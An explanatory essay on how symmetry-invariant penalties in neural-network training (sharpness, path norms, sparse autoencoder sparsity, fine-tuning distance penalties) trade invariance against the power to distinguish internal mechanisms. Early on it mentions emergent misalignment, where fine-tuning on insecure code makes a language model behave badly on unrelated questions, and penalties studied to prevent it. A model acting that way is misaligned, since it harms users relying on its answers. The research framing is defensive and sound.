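# How much invariance a regulariser can have and still constrain a network's internal mechanism

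## What is an invariant penalty, and what is meant by a mechanism?

An invariant penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss whose value stays the same when the network's weights change in some stated way, for example by rescaling or rotation. Researchers build such penalties because many different weight settings give exactly the same outputs. If a penalty varies among those settings, training can lower it without changing anything the designer cared about. Invariance prevents this, but it also means the penalty can't steer training away from differences that leave its value unchanged. A designer therefore has to decide how much invariance a penalty can have while still constraining how the network works inside.

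### Weights, penalties and reference models

A neural network turns an input x into an output through a long chain of multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. The full list of weights, θ, determines the function f(x; θ) that the network computes. Training adjusts θ to lower a loss, which measures how badly the outputs match the training data. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on narrower data.

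A penalty, also known as a regulariser, makes some solutions costlier than others:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts. In fine-tuning, the penalty often measures distance from a reference model, a frozen copy of the network from before fine-tuning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested two such penalties as ways to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a language model behave badly on unrelated questions. Their KL penalty compares the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to each next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions agree. It is a function-space penalty, meaning that it depends on the weights only through the outputs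 they produce. Their other penalty, LDIFS, is the squared distance between the two models' activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Kaczér and colleagues used the activations from every fifth layer to save memory.

### Gaming a penalty with two weights

The smallest network that shows the problem has one hidden unit and two weights:

f(x) = w₂·w₁·x

The hidden activation is h = w₁x. A designer might penalise h², hoping that a small activation means the network makes little use of whatever h encodes. With w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and x = 1, the activation is 2, the penalty is 4 and the output is 6. Halving w₁ and doubling w₂ reduces both the activation and the penalty to 1 but leaves the output at 6. After ten such changes in total, the penalty is below four millionths, but the network relies on h exactly as much as before. This is an example of gaming a penalty,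 which means lowering the measured quantity without changing the property it stands for.

The same thing happens in practice with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks trained to rewrite a language model's activations as a combination of a few features, with a penalty on the size of the feature activations (the "latents"). *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes that the usual L1 penalty, a sum of absolute values, "can be gamed by making the latents arbitrarily small". The decoder, which corresponds to w₂, grows to compensate. Both that paper and *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) prevent this by fixing each decoder column at length one. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) states the problem more generally. With a linear decoder, rescaling can bring any smooth activation penalty whose minimum lies at zero arbitrarily close to zero.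 Adding a second penalty, on the decoder weights, prevents this.

### Groups, orbits and fibres

Halving one weight and doubling the other changes the weights but leaves the output unchanged on every input. Such a change is a function-preserving transformation, or symmetry. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write the condition as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every transformation g in the set, every weight setting θ and every input x. They also discuss looser symmetries that preserve only the loss, or only the outputs on particular data. Those don't count here, because they can change the function the network computes.

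For the two-weight network the symmetries are

(w₁, w₂) → (c·w₁, w₂/c), for any nonzero number c.

These rescalings form a group, because c = 1 changes nothing, applying c and then d is the same as applying cd, and 1/c undoes c. The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that the rescalings can turn it into. The orbit of (2, 3) is the whole hyperbola w₁w₂ = 6, including the branch on which both weights are negative. A smaller group can have smaller orbits. If c must be positive, for example, the orbit of (2, 3) no longer includes (−2, −3).

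The fibre is the set of all weight settings that compute the same function, whether or not some convenient group connects them. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) shows where orbit and fibre differ in this example. They coincide when w₁w₂ is not zero. When w₁w₂ is zero, the network outputs 0 on every input. The settings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) all compute that function, but no rescaling turns any of them into another, so the fibre of the zero function contains three separate orbits. Orbit and fibre can also differ in larger networks. For example, some ReLU networks have "hidden" symmetries that the standard list below does not cover.

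A penalty P is invariant under a group if P(g·θ) = P(θ) for every g in the group and every θ. On the two-weight network, (w₁w₂)² is invariant under rescaling, but h² is not. The sum w₁² + w₂² is not invariant either, since it is 13 at (2, 3) and 18.25 at (4, 1.5). However, rescaling cannot reduce it below 2|w₁w₂|, which is 12 here. So even without invariance, a penalty can have a positive lower bound under rescaling, which is why the extra penalty on decoder weights works for sparse autoencoders.

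Quotienting out a group means treating each orbit as a single point. Setting aside the zero case, quotienting out the rescalings leaves only the product w₁w₂, which determines the function the network computes. An invariant penalty on this network can therefore depend only on its outputs. Larger networks have more internal structure and more symmetries.

### The standard symmetries of a network

In the table, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each hidden unit separately. X holds one token (a word or piece of a word) per row.

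| Part of the network | What it computes | Change that preserves the function | Allowed matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two linear layers | W₂W₁x | W₁ → MW₁, W₂ → W₂M⁻¹ | M invertible |
| Hidden layer | W₂σ(W₁x) | W₁ → PW₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ | P a permutation |
| Hidden layer with ReLU | W₂max(0, W₁x) | W₁ → DW₁, W₂ → W₂D⁻¹ | D diagonal, all entries positive |
| Attention, query–key | XQKᵀXᵀ | Q → QA, K → K(A⁻¹)ᵀ | A invertible |
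| Attention, value–output | XVO | V → VB, O → B⁻¹O | B invertible |

Permutation relabels the hidden units. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, prove that this leaves the network's function unchanged. Because σ acts on every unit in the same way, σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), and the next layer's Pᵀ cancels the P. Rescaling works for ReLU, max(0, z), because max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z) for any positive α. This is the two-weight example applied to each unit, but with only positive factors allowed. The allowed rescalings depend on the nonlinearity, and a tanh unit permits only a change of sign.

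Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between positions in a text. The query matrix Q and key matrix K determine how strongly each position draws on every other, and the value matrix V and output matrix O determine what it receives. The layer's output depends on these matrices only through the products QKᵀ and VO, so inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two factors of either product changes nothing. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose working with these products directly. A layer usually has several attention heads, and reordering them doesn't change the output either. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, study single attention layers without position-dependent terms. They show that, outside a negligible set of weights, two such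 layers that compute the same function differ only in the order of their heads and by invertible matrices of these two kinds.

Many current language models use rotary position embeddings, which shrink the query–key group. These embeddings rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on a token's position. This puts a rotation matrix between Q and Kᵀ, so the matrix A cancels only if it commutes with all of those rotations. Tran, Bui and colleagues show that this leaves one rotation and one scaling factor for each two-dimensional plane that the embedding rotates. For a head of width 128, the freedom falls from 128² = 16,384 adjustable numbers to 128. The value–output group keeps its full size. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that rotates weights to make them easier to store at low precision, therefore uses the value–output rotations and omits the query–key ones as too few to help.

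### Invariance when there is a reference model

A distance from a reference model involves two networks, so we must specify which of them changes when we call the distance invariant. For a fixed set of inputs, the trained model's activations at a chosen layer form a matrix H, the representation, with one row per input. The reference model's activations for the same inputs form a matrix H₀. A squared-distance penalty like LDIFS is then ‖H − H₀‖², the sum of the squared differences between matching entries.

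The penalty stays the same if both representations undergo the same rotation, because rotation preserves lengths. This is called joint invariance. The penalty can change if only the trained model's representation is rotated. For example, suppose both models are linear networks and have activations (1, 0) at a two-unit layer for some input, so the penalty is 0. If the trained model's activations are rotated a quarter turn to (0, 1) and its next layer reverses the rotation, the output stays the same but the penalty rises to 2.

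One-sided invariance means that the value stays the same when only the trained model is transformed. This is the property that matters in fine-tuning, because the reference model is frozen and training changes only the other network. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) includes it in its definition of invariance for measures that compare representations, which requires the score to stay the same when each representation undergoes its own, separately chosen transformation from the group. Leaving the reference unchanged gives the one-sided case.

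Some penalties on activations have the one-sided property. The matrix HHᵀ lists the inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs. Rotating the trained model's activations by R doesn't change this matrix, because (HR)(HR)ᵀ = HRRᵀHᵀ = HHᵀ, so the penalty ‖HHᵀ − H₀H₀ᵀ‖² is one-sidedly invariant under rotation. A KL penalty on outputs is one-sidedly invariant under every function-preserving transformation.

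Real networks don't allow every rotation of a representation, though. An ordinary ReLU layer allows permutations and positive rescalings but rules out most rotations. François and Ravera point out that normalisation layers also reduce the symmetry of a full transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

### Mechanism as a level of description

Computer science has an older version of the question of what counts as the same computation. Mergesort sorts a list by splitting it in half, sorting each half and merging the results. Quicksort picks one element, separates the smaller items from the larger ones and repeats the process on each part. Both compute the same function, from a list to the sorted list. If each student in a class writes mergesort, they will produce many different programs but only one algorithm. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, therefore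 places algorithms between programs and functions, and defines an algorithm as a set of programs that are "essentially" the same. The strictest standard makes every program its own algorithm, while the loosest treats all programs for a function as one algorithm, so that mergesort and quicksort count as the same. He writes that where to draw the line between these extremes is "really a subjective decision", and *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) also casts doubt on there being one right answer.

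A neural network's exact weights correspond to the program. A mechanism is the internal computation that produces the outputs, described up to a stated rule for when two computations count as the same. The rule has to be coarser than equality of weights, because otherwise relabelling two hidden units would create a new mechanism. It also has to be finer than equality of outputs, because otherwise "mechanism" would mean the same as "function". This fits how researchers who reverse-engineer networks use the term. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes weights as implementing "neural algorithms", step by step. But researchers usually don't state the rule, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the field does not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

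An experiment in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) shows why the rule needs stating. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six transformers to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and check the result. The other two count how often each number appears, since a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 is correct unless one of them repeats. Sun and Toneva then generated 100 variants of each transformer. All 600 networks scored 96% or better, so they compute nearly the same function, though not necessarily an identical one. They have two mechanisms if we distinguish only sorting from counting, but six if we also distinguish the procedures within each group. The weights don't determine which description to use, and Sun and Toneva define an interpretation only relative to a chosen level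 of abstraction.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) describe two risks in choosing a group for claims about representations. A larger group leaves fewer quantities invariant, while with a smaller one we can mistake an accident of coordinates for a property of the representation. Choosing the group under which a penalty is invariant carries similar risks. If the group is too small, the penalty can rise when hidden units are merely relabelled, or fall under a rescaling that leaves the network's function unchanged. If the group is too large, the penalty has the same value for a network that sorts and a network that counts. The question is which internal differences a penalty should ignore, and whether any choice of group can stop a network from lowering its penalty through such rescalings and still favour one mechanism over another.

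## What goes wrong when a penalty has too little invariance?

If a penalty varies along an orbit, training can lower it just by moving the weights along that orbit, as happens with sparse autoencoders. Even when such a quantity is only measured and not minimised, two equivalent versions of the same network can get different scores. Gradient-based importance scores have this problem, and so does sharpness, which measures how fast the loss rises when the weights move away from a minimum. Researchers have been developing more invariant versions of sharpness for several years, and their results also show how much the added invariance helps.

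### The sparsity penalty of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector of activations x as a weighted sum of decoder vectors:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here fᵢ ≥ 0 is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is its decoder vector. The L1 penalty is the sum of the fᵢ and is meant to push most of them to zero.

Ordinary training tends to shrink f₁, which lowers the penalty, and lengthen d₁, which restores the reconstruction. If nothing limits the length of the decoder vectors, the penalty can approach zero without any feature switching off.

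Instead of fixing every decoder vector at length one, a designer can let the lengths vary and weight each activation by the length of its decoder vector. The penalty becomes f₁‖d₁‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖, and any rescaling cancels. Everywhere on a rescaling orbit, this weighted penalty equals the plain L1 penalty at the point the first repair picks out, where every decoder vector has length one.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, one of the papers that fix the lengths, also replaces the L1 penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest activations on each input. At most k features can then be active on each input, regardless of rescaling.

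Neither repair fixes every problem with an L1 penalty. Suppose a feature's correct activation is a, the autoencoder's activation for it is f, and its decoder vector has length one. Minimising (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2 (when a is larger than λ/2), so the autoencoder underestimates the activation of every active feature. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* calls this shrinkage and changes the architecture to reduce it. Making the penalty invariant under rescaling can't remove shrinkage, because rescaling doesn't cause it.

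### Gradient scores

The gradient of the loss measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Engineers often treat a large gradient as a sign that a part of the network is important, for example when choosing which attention heads to remove to make a model smaller. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested whether such choices stay the same when the weights change but the network's function does not.

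Suppose we multiply a head's query matrix by c and divide its key matrix by c. The head's output stays the same, but the query gradient shrinks by a factor of c and the key gradient grows by the same factor. If q and k are the sizes of the original query and key gradients, the head's squared score becomes

k²c² + q²/c².

This can't fall below 2kq but has no upper limit, so we can raise the heads' scores one after another until they are in any order we like. Kim proves this for any set of components that can be rescaled independently and have nonzero gradients.

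Kim checked that each rescaled model still made the same predictions, then recomputed the scores. In 66 tests on single attention layers of sentence classifiers, typically only one of the three highest-scoring heads remained in the top three after rescaling. The rescaling also affected a method for private training that caps the gradient of each training example to limit that example's influence. It changed whether an example exceeded the cap for a median of 20.8% of examples, and for half of them in the worst test.

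These differences can greatly affect accuracy when the scores are used to decide which heads to remove. Kim ranked all the heads in a model and removed the lowest-scoring 15%. For one sentiment classifier, the rankings from the original trained weights and the rescaled weights disagreed about only four of the 22 heads to remove. Removing the heads chosen with the original weights reduced accuracy to 50.92%, which is about chance, while removing those chosen with the rescaled weights left it at 94.84%.

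This was the largest gap in 14 such tests, and Kim chose the rescalings. The published models in the study were already close to balanced, and factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 were enough to equalise their paired matrices. But some standard compression methods rescale weights in the same way before a step that uses the gradients. Mild rescaling also produced a gap of 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task, but changed accuracy by less than one point on the sentiment task.

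Three alternatives gave the same top three heads in all 66 tests:

- removing each head and measuring the effect on the model's outputs
- multiplying the size of each gradient by the size of its weights, so that c cancels
- balancing the paired matrices before computing the gradients

A fine-tuning penalty that used raw gradients to decide which heads to hold in place could protect different heads in two copies of the same model. Any of these three scores would prevent that under the rescalings Kim tested, but they wouldn't guarantee a good choice of heads. Kim notes that after balancing, both copies give the same list of heads, but removing those heads can still damage the model.

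### Sharpness and the rescaling problem

Since the 1990s, many researchers have suspected that networks generalise better to new data when training ends at a flat minimum of the loss. The intuition is that the loss surface for new data is a slightly shifted version of the one for training data, and a small shift raises the loss less where the surface is flat. Some training methods, such as sharpness-aware minimisation, penalise sharpness directly.

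The usual measures of sharpness come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Suppose the two-weight network has one training example, with x = 1 and target 6, and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 6)². Every point with w₁w₂ = 6 is a minimum. The trace of the Hessian, which measures the average curvature, is w₁² + w₂² at these points. It is 13 at (2, 3) and 900.04 at (0.2, 30), although both settings compute the same function.

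Laurent Dinh and colleagues made this objection for ReLU networks in 2017, showing that rescaling can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp. A network that generalises well can therefore have very high sharpness. Rescaling can't make a minimum look arbitrarily flat, at least in this example, because the trace has the lower bound of 12 noted earlier. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related effect in shallow networks, where some of the degeneracy of the loss surface comes from how the weights represent the function rather than from the function itself.

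In 2021, Kwon and colleagues proposed a fix called adaptive sharpness. It moves each weight by up to the same proportion of its own size, rather than by up to the same amount. If both weights grow by 10%, their product goes from 6 to 7.26 and the loss rises to about 0.79, whether the weights start at (2, 3), (0.2, 30) or anywhere else on the orbit.

### Does rescaling-invariant sharpness predict generalisation?

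Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on much larger networks than earlier studies used. They ranked the models by sharpness and by test error, then compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree and −1 when one reverses the other.

For 56 image models trained from scratch, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was near zero or negative. Among 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings, sharpness didn't identify those with the lowest ImageNet error, and the flatter versions consistently did worse on altered kinds of images. For 50 fine-tuned copies of BERT, a language model, the correlation was no higher than 0.04, even on a test where their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

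Andriushchenko and colleagues then trained smaller networks under more controlled conditions. Among ResNets, a standard type of image network, sharpness did predict test error when they compared only models with the same data augmentation. When they compared all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the networks' output scores. Normalisation matters because adaptive sharpness isn't invariant to the scale of those scores. If a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its output scores reduces the sharpness without changing any predicted class.

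Part of the explanation may be that sharpness mostly followed the learning rate, the size of the steps in training, with higher rates giving lower sharpness. Higher rates can help when training a ResNet from scratch, but in fine-tuning they can damage features the model learned earlier. Low sharpness could therefore accompany better results when training from scratch and worse results in fine-tuning.

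### Adding larger symmetry groups

Another possible explanation is that adaptive sharpness still has too little invariance. It is invariant to rescaling, but an attention layer's function also stays the same when any invertible matrix and its inverse are inserted between its paired factors. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) calculate that this makes half the parameters of a simple attention layer redundant. They propose geodesic sharpness, which is invariant under the full group of these transformations.

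The two-weight network shows how it works. Some small changes to the weights only move along the orbit, so geodesic sharpness leaves them out. The changes that remain increase or decrease both weights by the same proportion. To compare the sizes of these changes we need a metric, which is a rule for measuring length, and the metric has to give the same answer at every point on the orbit. If the weights change by δ₁ and δ₂, two squared lengths with this property are

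(δ₁/w₁)² + (δ₂/w₂)² and (δ₁w₂)² + (δ₂w₁)².

Geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance, measured along the curves that count as straight under the chosen metric. Da Silva and colleagues approximate these curves for transformers. Keeping only the first term of the approximation gives existing adaptive measures.

They compared the measures on three sets of networks, including the same 72 CLIP models. This time the target was the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. Each diagonal network in the table consists of copies of the two-weight network side by side, one for each input.

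| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, first metric | Geodesic, second metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models on sentence pairs | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The correlation is stronger with geodesic sharpness in every row, which suggests that leaving out the symmetries had hidden a real relationship. But its sign varies. The sharpest CLIP models had the smallest generalisation gaps, while among the BERT models the flattest did. If these correlations are causal, a penalty on geodesic sharpness would help BERT and harm CLIP. Da Silva and colleagues say the measure has limited use as a predictor until someone understands why the sign varies.

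*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) defines flatness as the trace of the Hessian after quotienting out the symmetries, so a low value means a flat minimum. For networks that fit their training data exactly, Miyagawa proves that if small deviations from the minimum don't grow on average in one training step, this trace is at most 2B/η, where B is the number of examples in each step and η is the learning rate. A low trace limits how sharply the output can change as the input changes. With further assumptions about how well the training data cover the possible inputs, this gives a bound on the error on new data. Miyagawa checked the 2B/η bound on a network with ten hidden units and 25 training examples, and it held in all 11 stable cases. This check doesn't show whether flatter networks have lower test error.

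Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, measure sharpness by multiplying the Hessian by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the output probabilities change when the weights change. They report that this sharpness tracks generalisation on two small image datasets. I find their theory less convincing. Moving along a rescaling orbit doesn't change the outputs, so the Fisher matrix is zero in that direction and has no inverse. Their experiments avoid this by using only the matrix's diagonal and adding a small constant. These changes make the measure only approximately invariant, as they acknowledge for the diagonal. Their bound on the generalisation gap also gets smaller as sharpness increases, which is the opposite of what they conclude from it.

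### Why invariant measures can disagree

Invariance is a fairly weak requirement, and many different measures meet it. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, study changes of coordinates, which describe the same weights with different numbers. They show that Hessian-based measures become invariant with any choice of metric, provided the metric changes along with the coordinates. They don't claim that this makes the measures better at predicting generalisation. Invariance under symmetries requires more of the metric, because lengths must agree along each orbit, but the two metrics above show that more than one still qualifies.

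Andriushchenko and colleagues found a case where the choice between average-case and worst-case adaptive sharpness matters and both can be calculated exactly. A diagonal linear network multiplies each input by a coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ and adds up the results. With suitably scaled perturbations, its average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and its worst-case sharpness is the largest absolute value. Both are invariant under rescaling. For a network with coefficients (3, 0, 0), both measures equal 3. For one with coefficients (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), the average-case measure is 4.5 and the worst-case measure is 1.5. Penalising average-case sharpness therefore favours the first network, while penalising worst-case sharpness favours the second.

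Which measure is more useful depends on the data. If only a few inputs affect the answer, a low sum is a good sign, because networks with a low sum tend to have few large coefficients. If many inputs matter about equally, a low maximum is more informative. In 200 diagonal networks trained on a task where 90% of the true coefficients were zero, the average-case measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, while the worst-case measure could be negatively correlated with it. This may be why da Silva and colleagues, who used worst-case measures on a similar task, found negative correlations for their diagonal networks. The rescaling symmetry is the same whether or not the true coefficients are sparse, so we can't use it to choose between the two measures.

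## Why does each added symmetry cost a penalty some power to tell mechanisms apart?

Adding invariance to a penalty can remove its ability to favour one mechanism over another. This follows from the definitions of orbit and fibre, and a network with four weights is enough to show what the penalty loses with each kind of invariance.

### From orbits to fibres

Let G be a group of function-preserving transformations. A G-invariant penalty has a single value on each orbit of G, so it can't favour one point of an orbit over another. Let H be a larger group that contains G. Every H-invariant penalty is also G-invariant, because H includes every transformation in G, but a G-invariant penalty may not be H-invariant.

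Suppose a symmetry group H contains a smaller group G. Every H-invariant penalty is also G-invariant, so enlarging the group from G to H never makes a new distinction possible. It rules one out whenever H joins two orbits that are separate under G. If θ₁ and θ₂ lie in different orbits of G but in the same orbit of H, a G-invariant penalty can distinguish them, for example by being 0 on the G-orbit of θ₁ and 1 everywhere else, but every H-invariant penalty has the same value at both.

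Orbits can keep growing until they fill the fibres. The largest possible group contains every one-to-one rearrangement of the weight settings that preserves the function, however irregular. For any two settings in the same fibre, this group includes the transformation that swaps them and leaves everything else alone, so its orbits are the whole fibres. If f_θ is the function that the weights θ compute, a penalty R that is invariant under this group must have the form

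R(θ) = r(f_θ).

This is a function-space penalty, so function-space penalties are the ones with the most invariance possible.

### The function part and the excess

We can split any penalty P that has a lower bound into two parts. Let m(f) be the lowest value that P takes, or approaches, on the fibre of f. Then

P(θ) = m(f_θ) + e(θ),

where e(θ) is the excess over that minimum and is never negative. The total loss becomes

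total loss = task loss + λ·m(f_θ) + λ·e(θ).

The task loss and m(f_θ) depend only on the function, so two weight settings that compute the same function can differ in total loss only through the excess. Only the excess can therefore favour one mechanism over another with the same outputs. For a function-space penalty, the excess is zero everywhere.

The function part can still affect the mechanism indirectly by leading training to a different function that needs a different internal computation. But a designer could get the same effect by penalising m(f_θ) alone, which is a function-space penalty.

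A large excess isn't necessarily useful. For the penalty h² on the two-weight network, the minimum over each fibre is zero, so the whole penalty is excess, and training could lower it towards zero just by rescaling the weights. Making a penalty invariant under a group removes any variation in the excess along that group's orbits, including variation the designer wanted to keep.

### Four networks with the same output

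Suppose a network has one input, two linear hidden units and one output. The incoming weights are a = (a₁, a₂) and the outgoing weights are b = (b₁, b₂), so

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x = (a·b)x.

If the training data require f(x) = x, every setting with a·b = 1 is a solution. The table compares four of them. The path norm, |a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂|, adds the absolute contributions of the two paths from input to output.

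| Solution | a | b | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squares | Path norm | a·b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (10, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 10.1 | 100.01 | 1 | 1 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | (1, 1) | (2, −1) | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

A and B use only the first hidden unit. C uses both, with contributions of 0.36 and 0.64. In D the first unit contributes 2 and the second contributes −1, so the two paths partly cancel. The smallest number in each column is also the minimum over the whole fibre, so subtracting it from each entry gives that entry's excess.

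The sum of absolute weights distinguishes all four solutions. Swapping the two units or changing signs leaves the sum the same, but most other function-preserving changes alter it. But B has the largest excess, 8.1, even though it is a rescaling of A and its paths make exactly the same contributions. The cancellation in D, a more interesting internal difference, produces an excess of only 3.

The sum of squares, the usual weight-decay penalty, is invariant under rotation. Rotating both weight vectors of A by about 53 degrees gives C, so A and C both have a penalty of 2. The penalty therefore can't favour a network that uses one unit over a network that spreads the same work across two. It still penalises B heavily for its scale.

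The path norm is invariant under rescaling, so A and B have the same value. C has that value too, because its contributions are both positive and add up to 1. Only D has an excess. On this fibre, the excess is positive exactly when the two contributions have opposite signs, so the penalty detects only cancellation.

The last column is the same for every solution. The output depends only on a·b, so a function-space penalty cannot tell these networks apart.

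If a penalty is invariant under all invertible 2×2 matrices, it can depend only on a·b whenever a·b is nonzero. Such a matrix M changes a to Ma and b to (M⁻¹)ᵀb, which leaves a·b unchanged. For any a and b with a·b = c, where c is not zero, we can choose M with a as its first column and any nonzero vector perpendicular to b as its second. The columns aren't parallel, because a is not perpendicular to b, so M is invertible. It turns the incoming weights (1, 0) into a and the outgoing weights (c, 0) into b. All settings with the same nonzero value of a·b therefore lie in a single orbit, and the penalty is the same for all of them. For D, the columns (1, 1) and (1, 2) work.

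When a·b = 0 there are several orbits, but each comes arbitrarily close to the setting where all four weights are zero. A continuous invariant penalty must therefore take the same value on all of them.

Enlarging a symmetry group doesn't always reduce a penalty's power to tell mechanisms apart. We can choose the length of the second column so that M has determinant 1. Matrices with determinant 1 can therefore take any point of the fibre to any other when a·b is not zero, so allowing all invertible matrices removes no further distinctions there.

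### Training can still favour a solution

A penalty with no excess gives A, B, C and D the same value, but training still ends at particular weights, which depend on the starting point and the optimiser.

For example, suppose the target changes to f(x) = 0.5x and we take one gradient step of size 0.1 on the loss ½(a·b − 0.5)². Starting from A, the slope a·b falls from 1 to about 0.90. Starting from B, which computes the same function, it falls to about −4.0. The small outgoing weight in B has a gradient 100 times as large as the incoming weight's, so the step overshoots.

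Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, found the same sensitivity in networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 ReLU units each. Before training, they rescaled randomly chosen units without changing the function the network computed. Ordinary gradient descent then performed far worse on four image datasets, often with errors too large to fit on the plots. Their method, which adjusts each step using path products, produced the same training curve from both starting points. Rescaling can also speed up training. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, rescaled the initial weights so that a network reached the same accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset in 1.5 times fewer passes through the data.

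If a penalty has no excess, training may still favour some mechanisms over others, but any preference among networks with the same function comes from something other than the penalty.

### Rotation and rescaling do not lie on one scale

We can say that H has more invariance than G when H contains G, but in many pairs neither group contains the other. For example, most rotations are not rescalings, and vice versa.

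The example shows what this means for a penalty. The sum of squares distinguishes A from B but not A from C. A rescaling-invariant penalty can do the reverse. Neyshabur and colleagues define a family of path norms that raise each path's contribution to a power p before adding. With p = 2 the penalty is

√((a₁b₁)² + (a₂b₂)²),

which is 1 for A and B, 0.73 for C and 2.24 for D. Each penalty makes a distinction that the other can't, so neither kind of invariance is simply stronger. A designer has to choose which differences to give up as well as how many.

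Requiring both kinds of invariance takes away much more of a penalty's power to tell mechanisms apart than requiring either one. Every 2×2 matrix with positive determinant is a rotation, then a positive rescaling of the two units, then another rotation, so a penalty invariant under both rotation and rescaling is invariant under all of these matrices. These matrices are enough to connect any two settings with the same nonzero a·b, so the two requirements together remove all the excess on these fibres, while either alone leaves some.

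### Comparing particular penalties

The argument about groups sets an upper limit on what any G-invariant penalty can distinguish, but a particular penalty may fall far short of that limit. The ordinary path norm, with p = 1, is invariant under the same rescalings as the version with p = 2, but it has the same value for A and C. Even a penalty with very little invariance can fail to reflect an important difference. For example, a₁² changes under most rotations and rescalings, but it equals 1 for both A and D.

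As with average-case and worst-case sharpness, two penalties with the same invariance can also favour different networks. With p = 2 the path norm is lower for C than for A, so it rewards spreading the work across units. We could instead add the square roots of the absolute contributions:

√|a₁b₁| + √|a₂b₂|.

This is also invariant under rescaling, but it is 1 for A and 1.4 for C, so it favours using a single unit.

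Adding invariance can therefore improve a penalty if the designer wanted to ignore the differences it removes. Replacing the sum of squares with the path norm removes the penalty on B's scale but keeps the penalty on D's cancellation. The change also loses no ability to distinguish A from C, because the sum of squares couldn't tell them apart.

### Path norms in larger networks

In a deeper network, a path runs from an input through one unit in each layer to an output, and its contribution is the product of all the weights along it. Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change these products, because the factors on the unit's incoming and outgoing weights cancel.

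Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number of paths in ResNet18, a fairly small image network, at around 10⁵³, which is far too many to list. But we can calculate the ordinary path norm without listing them. In a simple ReLU network without biases, we replace each weight by its absolute value, set every input to 1 and add up the outputs. For D this gives 1·2 + 1·1 = 3. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues timed the calculation for ResNet18 at 15 milliseconds on one graphics processor (*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, 2024).

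Gonon and colleagues describe the list of path products, Φ(θ), as an intermediate space between the weights and the function. It has finitely many entries, like the weights, and doesn't change under rescaling. The network's output depends on Φ(θ) and on which paths are active for the input, meaning that every ReLU unit along them is switched on. They also prove a bound for two networks in which no pair of matching weights has opposite signs:

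‖f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)‖₁ ≤ max(1, ‖x‖_∞) · ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁.

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute entries and ‖x‖_∞ is the largest absolute entry of x. If θ′ is a frozen reference model, a penalty on the right-hand distance is one-sidedly invariant under rescaling and, provided the signs match, limits how far the outputs can move. But identical outputs do not guarantee a small distance. A and D have identical outputs, yet their path products, (1, 0) and (2, −1), are a distance of 2 apart. The distance therefore constrains the function and part of the mechanism.

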